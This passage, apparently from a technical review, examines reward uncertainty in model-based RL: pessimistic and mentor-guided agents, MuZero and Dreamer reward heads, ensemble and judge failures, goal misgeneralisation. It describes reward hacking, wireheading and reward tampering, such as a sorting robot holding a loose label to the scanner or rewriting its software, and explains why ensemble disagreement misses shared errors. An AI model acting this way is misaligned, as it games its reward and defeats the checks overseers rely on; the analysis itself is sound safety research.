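A larger $\beta$ means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule turns this model of the designer into a distribution over $w^*$. The training maps contain no lava, so changing lava's weight would not have changed the robot's behaviour on them. Alice's reward therefore provides almost no information about that weight.

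Suppose the shortest path crosses one lava cell and a detour adds a penalty of 2. If the sampled reward weights for lava are −10, 0 and 10, their average is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward crosses the lava. A robot that maximises its return under the worst sampled weights takes the detour, because crossing would lose 10 if the weight were −10.

In grid-world tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added 5 per cent lava to the test maps and counted how often the robot entered it. Risk-averse planning reliably avoided lava when the robot had a separate feature for each terrain. It also worked when lava was recognisable only from a pattern across 50 raw measurements. It did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target. In that case, the robot had to find weights on the raw measurements that reproduced the behaviour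 planned from the classifier's labels, and estimate the uncertainty in those weights.

The planner needs a reference point here too, since shifting all the features by a constant can change which trajectory has the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried measuring rewards relative to the starting state, to typical behaviour in training, and to the other available trajectories. Typical training behaviour worked best, which they attribute to the similarity of the training and test maps. The choice matters because the reference becomes the default when the robot compares it with one alternative, and the robot takes the alternative only if it scores higher than the reference under every sampled reward function.

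They also compared joint and pointwise minima, and the pointwise version was substantially more robust. They suspect this was because their sample of reward functions was limited. Suppose four terrain types matter, and each sampled function has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving any one of them a low enough weight. Among 50 samples, there is a 98 per cent chance that every terrain has a low weight in at least one sample, but only a 0.5 per cent chance that at least one sample has low weights for all four. The pointwise minimum works even if the low weights come from different samples. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists both versions as options.

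The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. The method also fails if no weights can express what Alice wants. For example, if the features are the red, green and blue values of each cell, a linear reward probably can't penalise lava without giving other terrain the wrong reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead builds its set from reward functions that correlate with the written one. Its policies had better worst-case performance than those of an earlier method, ORPO, but the guarantee depends on the true reward correlating with the written one as strongly as the designers assume.

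### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, take the worst case over complete world models, each of which predicts both observations and rewards from the entire history. Their agent is an idealised one with unlimited computing power. It starts with a prior probability for each model in a countable set and updates these by Bayes' rule. At every step it takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, and finds the policy with the best worst-case value among them:

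$$\pi^\beta_t = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$ is the set of models the agent has kept, $h_{<t}$ is the history, and $V$ is the discounted future reward, scaled between 0 and 1. With a higher $\beta$, the agent keeps more models and is more pessimistic.

An agent this cautious might never try anything, so it has a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs. The mentor chooses the action if the sampled mentor's value in the sampled world exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0.

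The main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened. With $\mu$ as the true environment and $w(\mu)$ as its prior probability,

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, as long as its set of models includes an environment $\mu_E$ that is identical to the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$.

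Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true model, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at $c_E$. The chance that the true model's probability ever drops to a fraction $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. The models left out of $\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$ have a total probability below $1-\beta$, so the twin must be included whenever its probability exceeds $1-\beta$. When the twin is included, any action that would cause $E$ has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent takes an action with a positive value or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.

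The argument concerns uncertain rewards, even though the models also predict observations, because the twin differs from the truth only in the rewards after $E$. It also holds if the agent replans at every step, since it rules out the action that triggers $E$ and doesn't depend on the agent keeping to an earlier plan.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires $\beta = 0.9999999$. Letting the mentor act alone first would help, because the agent could begin with more confidence in the true model. If that raised $w(\mu)$ to 0.5, $\beta = 0.999995$ would be enough.

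The guarantee also doesn't cover events that the mentor causes. The agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. Both results hold with probability 1 if the sets of models contain the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, and if the true rewards always stay above some positive minimum. Neither result bounds how long this takes.

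The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0.5. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is.

The theorem applies equally to harmless or useful events, which are also unprecedented the first time they happen. In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before acting and would almost certainly be less likely to outperform a human. He was unsure how useful the agent would be at high levels of pessimism.

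## Whether a learned reward head meets the conditions for those guarantees

The worst-case guarantee requires the true reward function to be among the candidates, and the agent's behaviour to follow from the worst-case score. An agent with a reward head has no explicit list of candidates, but a penalty on its predicted reward implies one. Training the agent on $\hat r - u_r$ optimises its worst case over all reward functions within $u_r$ of the prediction. The standard versions of MuZero and Dreamer have no such penalty, so their only candidate is the predicted reward function.

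"True reward" can mean the function that produced the recorded numbers, which a reward head learns to predict, or what the designers wanted those numbers to measure. An agent that meets the conditions for the recorded reward may not meet them for the intended one.

### Deliveries or scans

Suppose a sorting robot earns a reward of 1 whenever a scanner at the loading bay reads a parcel's barcode. Every scan in the recordings came from a delivered parcel, so "reward for deliveries" and "reward for scans" fit the data equally well. If the robot holds a loose label in front of the scanner, it earns 1 at every step under "reward for scans" and nothing under "reward for deliveries". Delivering a parcel takes 100 steps, so it earns 0.01 per step under both.

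An agent that maximises the average over both hypotheses will use the loose label once it gives the scan hypothesis a probability above 1 per cent, whereas one that maximises the worst case will deliver parcels. Worst-case reasoning therefore works here only if both hypotheses are in the set, and training a reward head doesn't ensure that they stay there. If four heads all predict 1 for the loose label, they don't disagree, so the penalty is zero.

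*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent with a learned goal will run into this ambiguity. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and "no observation can refute that". The agent then has a reason to interfere with how its reward arrives. Researchers sometimes call this interference wireheading. The paper discusses risk aversion, myopia, imitation, quantilization and inverse reinforcement learning as possible remedies, and raises concerns about them.

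Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on a few assumptions and concerns agents that plan in an unknown environment and form hypotheses about their goal. A MuZero agent playing Atari can only move a joystick, so it can do little to interfere with the score counter. The problem is more realistic for a robot whose reward comes from a camera. For example, an arm trained with LOMPO may have stopped early because its classifier counted a slightly open drawer as closed.

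More experience doesn't resolve the ambiguity in favour of the reward the designers intended. If the sorting robot tries the loose label once, the log records a reward of 1, and the reward head learns to predict that. Its error on the recorded reward falls to zero, but its error on the intended reward is now 1.

### Tampering with the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between an agent changing the function that computes its reward and an agent corrupting the information that function receives. Holding up a loose label corrupts the information, while rewriting the scanner's software so that it always reports 1 would change the function.

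Their remedy for the first problem is current-RF optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues also describe in a separate post. The agent scores possible futures with its current reward function, even if its actions would change that function later. Suppose a plan rewrites the software so that every later step gives a reward of 100. If the current function rewards only scans, the plan scores zero for the rewrite and for the inflated rewards that follow.

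A planner with a frozen reward head works in a similar way, because it scores every imagined future with its current head. But the similarity no longer holds if the logs include a day when someone had already altered the software, because the head will have learned to predict 100 in those conditions and the planner will try to bring them about. DreamerV3 and MuZero normally keep training their reward heads on new experience, so a single accidental success at tampering can have the same effect.

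Freezing the head does nothing about corrupted information, because the current reward function also rewards a loose label. Everitt and colleagues propose separate design principles for that problem and argue that their principles together can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering. Lowering the predicted reward where reward heads disagree does not replace those principles.

### When every reward head makes the same mistake

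Most of the evidence on whether the members of a reward ensemble share errors comes from language models, where a reward model does the same job as a reward head. It learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores each new answer.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by pretraining five networks from different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. On held-out comparisons similar to the training data, the largest models for judging summaries were right 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs ranked 16 new summaries, they ranked different summaries first more than half the time.

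Those differences make an ensemble useful. The researchers used the reward models to pick the best of many sampled summaries and counted how often the choice beat an ordinary sample. The win rate was 85.3 per cent with a single model, 87.3 per cent with five models that shared their pretraining, and 90 per cent with five that didn't. The researchers judged the results using a larger reward model trained on the same data, so these figures may be too high. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average score, as in the corridor example, generally worked about as well as using the plain average.

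But the models in an ensemble also shared some biases, which training exaggerated. About 8 per cent of the answers in the human comparisons for a chat assistant contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50 per cent of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length in one task; in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that training moves the outputs far from the data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

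Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose the error of judge $j$ is $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ judges and the $u_j$ are independent. Let $\bar e$ be the error of their average score and $D$ the mean squared distance of their scores from that average. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j)$$

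The common error appears only in the first expression. If $c$ has a standard deviation of 1 and each $u_j$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, four judges typically differ from their average by about 0.17, while the average is typically wrong by about 1. Multiplying the penalty by six would make it roughly the right size overall, but it still wouldn't be larger where the common error is larger.

No method that uses only the reward heads' predictions can detect an error common to all of them. If four heads all predict 3, the true reward may be 3, or it may be 1 with every head overestimating by 2. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Detecting a common error requires outside evidence, such as a measurement of the true reward, or an additional assumption about how the errors behave.

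In their tests, a panel of four language-model judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. Their formula for the effective number of judges is $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, where $J$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. In the earlier search over 1,000 equally good plans, four independent graders reduced the winner's overestimate from 3.2 to 1.6, but four graders with this correlation would reduce it only to 2.6.

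Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The chosen answer was right 10.8 per cent of the time with a penalty for disagreement and 10.0 per cent with the plain average, a difference well within the noise. Using five judges instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The test is weak evidence about harder optimisation or other tasks, because the model that wrote the answers got only 3 per cent of them right. The researchers also tried to certify a limit on the judges' overestimate, but the limit they got from 80 pairs of answers was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

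Changing the formula for combining scores doesn't avoid the problem either. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the main rules from a single expression:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the average, a very small one gives the minimum, and values in between give approximately the average minus a multiple of the variance. For reward heads that predict 1, 1, 3 and 3, the result is 2 when $\beta$ is very large, 1.57 when $\beta = 1$, and 1 when $\beta$ is very small. If all four heads predict 3, the result is 3 for every $\beta$.

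More elaborate reward models have had similar trouble. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested three designs meant to resist reward hacking, one of which averages the weights of several models that share a starting point. All three scored biased answers higher than unbiased ones, and reinforcement learning against each made the bias more common.

Singha (2026) reports a more favourable result in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reducing reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in small decision problems and simulated robot tasks. The method discounts rewards where the value estimates in an ensemble disagree and where human annotators disagree. Annotator disagreement comes from outside the ensemble, so it can reveal some uncertainty that the ensemble doesn't capture, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the annotators make.

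Several reward heads in a Dreamer or MuZero agent would probably share more errors than these language-model ensembles. Even in Eisenstein and colleagues' least diverse ensembles, each member was a separately fine-tuned network, whereas reward heads on one latent state depend on the same encoder. A penalty on the heads' disagreement would account for some of the error in the recorded reward, but nobody could tell from their predictions how much error it missed.

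### Changing the reward estimate after training

If an engineer finds an overrated state after training and lowers the reward head's output there, the effect depends on which parts of the agent use the head when the agent acts.

PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, has no value head and searches for a sequence of actions with a high total predicted reward. If its reward head overrates a state within its planning horizon, the error affects its next decision. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) deliberately separates the reward head from the dynamics model. It keeps adjusting the dynamics model when the environment's physics changes, but freezes the reward head and encoder so that the objective doesn't change.

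A quick response to a new reward may still be a poor one. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022), planning with a pretrained world model and reward predictor gave generally weak results on new tasks. Results improved after 100,000 more frames of experience, but still trailed those of agents with a trained actor. *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* (2021) likewise found that planning with learned models did poorly without a good policy to propose actions. A new reward also requires new behaviour, for which the world model may be less accurate. *AnyGoal* (2026) reports that world models predict poorly when a new goal combines familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways.

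MuZero responds only partly to the edit. The search uses the lowered reward wherever its tree reaches the overrated state, but most of the score comes from the value head, whose estimates still include the old reward. The policy prior also directs simulations towards the old choice. Suppose the prior gives the old choice a probability of 99 per cent and the alternative 1 per cent. If the old choice has a rescaled return of 0.5 after the edit and the alternative starts at 0, MuZero's selection formula first picks the alternative after about 1,600 simulations, far more than the 50 that MuZero runs per move on Atari.

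A completely new reward is even harder for MuZero, because its model can be right about values while being wrong about observations, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes. If the new reward depends on an object that never affected the old one, the latent state may not represent that object. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects a variant of MuZero's loss to correct values for the agent's own behaviour policy, but this gives little assurance that values will be correct for the very different behaviour a new reward may require.

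Dreamer's actor and the policies that MOPO and MOReL produce don't respond until someone retrains them. Retraining doesn't require further interaction with the environment. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), the Plan2Explore agent first explored without a task. The researchers then supplied a reward function, used it to label the stored experience, and trained a reward predictor and a new policy entirely in imagination. The result was competitive with a Dreamer agent trained on the task from the start. A Dreamer agent trained only to run forward struggled with other tasks in the same body, apparently because its world model covered too little of what the body could do.

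An edit to the reward head also has to survive later training. If MuZero or DreamerV3 continues training on the old logs, the reward loss moves the head's predictions back towards the recorded rewards. To prevent this, the engineer must relabel the logs, freeze the head, or apply the penalty separately from the head's output.

### Agents that have to discover the change

In practice an agent may have to learn from experience that a reward has changed. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test for this. The agent first learns to head for the better of two goals, which are worth 4 and 2. The researchers then cut the better goal's reward to 1 and confine the agent to a small area around that goal while it trains. An ideal planner would learn the new reward there and head for the other goal from everywhere outside that area.

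The score counts the further training steps an agent needs, weighted by how often it still fails to reach the right goal. In a small grid world, a method that fully recalculated its plans from a learned model scored 0. On a task where a cart must climb a hill, MuZero scored between 2,240 and 6,120 depending on its settings, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a method without a world model. Doubling the number of simulations per move made little difference.

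van Seijen and colleagues suspect that MuZero adapts slowly because parts of it are tied to the policy it followed in training. A grid-world experiment supports this. A model that predicted one step ahead scored 1,680, while a model that predicted five steps ahead, under the agent's usual policy, scored 34,770. After the reward changed, those five-step predictions still described where the old policy would go.

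In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) ran an improved version of the test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, which had to control a simulated two-jointed arm from images. Neither adapted. PlaNet failed even though it plans with its reward head, because in these experiments the head was wrong. When the agents kept their old experience, the head went on overestimating the reduced reward. Clearing that experience let the head learn the new reward, but it forgot the rewards everywhere else.

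So the experiment doesn't show what either agent would do with a correct reward head. Later work comes closer to showing this. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposed discarding old experience only near the states the agent has just visited. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a modified agent learned a reward of about 1 for the changed goal, kept its estimate of about 2 for the other goal, and performed almost optimally. The standard PlaNet and Dreamer agents in that study failed again.

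### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when nobody has changed the reward. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy earns a correct reward throughout training, then competently pursues a different goal in new conditions. Losing skill in new conditions is a separate problem.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun. In this video game, a character runs through a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent did this less often when more of the training levels had a randomly placed coin.

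Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins throughout the level. Language models can fail in a similar way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to favour that position.

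*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training can fail to remove such policies. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of a thousand, ignoring it there lowers an average reward of 10 by only 0.01. The paper proposes minimising the largest regret on any level, where regret is the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. The rare level then has a regret of 10, so training has to reduce it. The paper proves that this makes the agent robust to the problem, and that maximising the average does not if such levels are rare enough. The method takes a worst case over situations instead of reward functions, so it needs a correct reward and a set of training levels that includes the unusual ones.

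In a model-based agent, the mistake could be in the reward head or in the actor. A reward head trained on the original levels might predict 10 for reaching the wall at the end, with or without a coin. A planner using that prediction would then send the agent to the wall. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a more accurate transition model can make this worse, because the planner then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

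The actor can fail even if the reward head is right. Dreamer's imagined rollouts start from recorded experience, so on the original levels the actor is trained almost entirely on rollouts with the coin at the end of the level. Running right earns the full predicted reward in those rollouts, so training gives the actor no incentive to learn anything more specific. A planner with the same reward head could turn towards a moved coin if its world model represented the coin correctly.

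An agent's uncertainty may give no warning before a mistake. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking helped, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask tended to ask only after a mistake. That internal state appeared not to represent the coin. These agents used PPO, a policy-gradient method without a world model. Dreamer trains its encoder with an image decoder, which makes the encoder more likely to represent the coin, although it can still lose small details.

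No published experiment appears to have tested goal misgeneralisation in a Dreamer or MuZero agent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest, with a discussion of planners that propose their own targets. It argues that a separate estimator can reject bad targets. The reward-change tests above don't test goal misgeneralisation, because they replace one reward with another instead of leaving two possible goals indistinguishable in training.

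Researchers could easily run the missing test by training DreamerV3 on the original CoinRun levels, moving the coin, and comparing the actor's behavior with the reward head's predictions at the coin and at the empty wall. If the head predicts 10 at the coin and 0 at the wall while the actor runs past the coin, then further training in imagination that starts from levels with moved coins could correct the actor. If the head predicts 10 at the wall, the same training would reinforce the mistake.

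### Whether the reward estimate is a usable handle

The case for treating a reward estimate as a handle is that it puts part of the objective where engineers can find and change it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, defends a related view in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which connects model-based reinforcement learning with the more familiar picture of an agent with desires. On his account, concepts in the world model acquire positive or negative value through learning, and the agent plans accordingly. Such an agent would mostly want the things that have tended to come just before a reward, rather than the reward signal itself.

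Byrnes offers this as a framework for how people might build artificial general intelligence, inspired by learning in the human brain, not as a finding about Dreamer or MuZero. It only partly supports the idea of a handle, because the desires he describes resemble a value head more than a reward head, and editing only the predicted reward leaves the learned values unchanged.

Turner is more sceptical in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that training with reward shapes how an agent makes decisions, but doesn't by itself make the agent value reward. In a note added in September 2023, he limited the essay to policy-gradient methods without a world model, such as PPO and REINFORCE. *when is reward ever the optimization target*,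 a forum question prompted by the essay, records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

PlaNet and MuZero fall outside Turner's stated scope because they search for high predicted reward, but this doesn't necessarily make an agent a reward optimiser by his definition. If the sorting robot's reward head predicts 1 for a loose label, a planner will choose the label over a delivery. If the head has learned to predict reward only for deliveries, the same planner will deliver parcels, even where a loose label would earn more.

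DreamerV3 has a world model, so Turner's essay doesn't strictly cover it, but it trains its actor with a policy gradient much like REINFORCE. The actor contains no reward estimate, and Turner's argument about how reward shapes a policy applies naturally to it. The reward head can therefore influence the actor only during training, whereas it can influence a planner's behaviour for as long as the agent runs.

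### What holds for each agent

The table applies the conditions to each agent in its published form.

| Agent | Rewards its score covers | Is the recorded reward covered? | Is the intended reward covered? | Effect of changing the reward estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Those within its penalty of the prediction | Only if the penalty exceeds the error, which nobody can check in advance | Only if the penalty also exceeds the gap between recorded and intended reward | None until the policy is retrained |
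| MOReL | The reward function that the designers supply | Yes, by assumption | Only if that function is right | None until the policy is retrained |
| MuZero | The prediction alone | Only if the prediction is exact | Only if the prediction matches it | Partial: old values and prior remain |
| DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 | The prediction alone | Only if the prediction is exact | Only if the prediction matches it | None until the actor is retrained |

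In MOPO, a policy's true return under the recorded reward is at least its penalised return in the model, provided that the penalty bounds the combined effect of reward and transition errors. This holds for any policy, so imperfect training can lower the return without invalidating the bound. However, the penalty MOPO uses in practice has not been proven to meet this condition, so the trained agent has no guarantee. The bound also applies to the exact penalised return, which the critic only estimates and can overestimate.

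MOReL's guarantee is about performance under the reward function the designers supply, so it doesn't cover errors in a learned reward head. It allows for limited errors in the transitions and starting states, but it too requires a correct detector of unknown state-action pairs, which the working version only approximates.

MuZero and Dreamer have no lower bound on their return under either reward. Their test scores are evidence about how they perform in similar conditions. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human play limits how far its behaviour can change, but doesn't bound its reward.

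A guarantee about the recorded reward carries over to the intended reward only if the two stay close. If the recorded reward exceeds the intended reward by at most $g$ at every step the policy takes, the intended return is at least the guaranteed return minus $g/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99 and $g = 0.001$, the subtracted term is 0.1. For the loose label, $g$ is 1 and the term is 100, the highest return the robot could earn.
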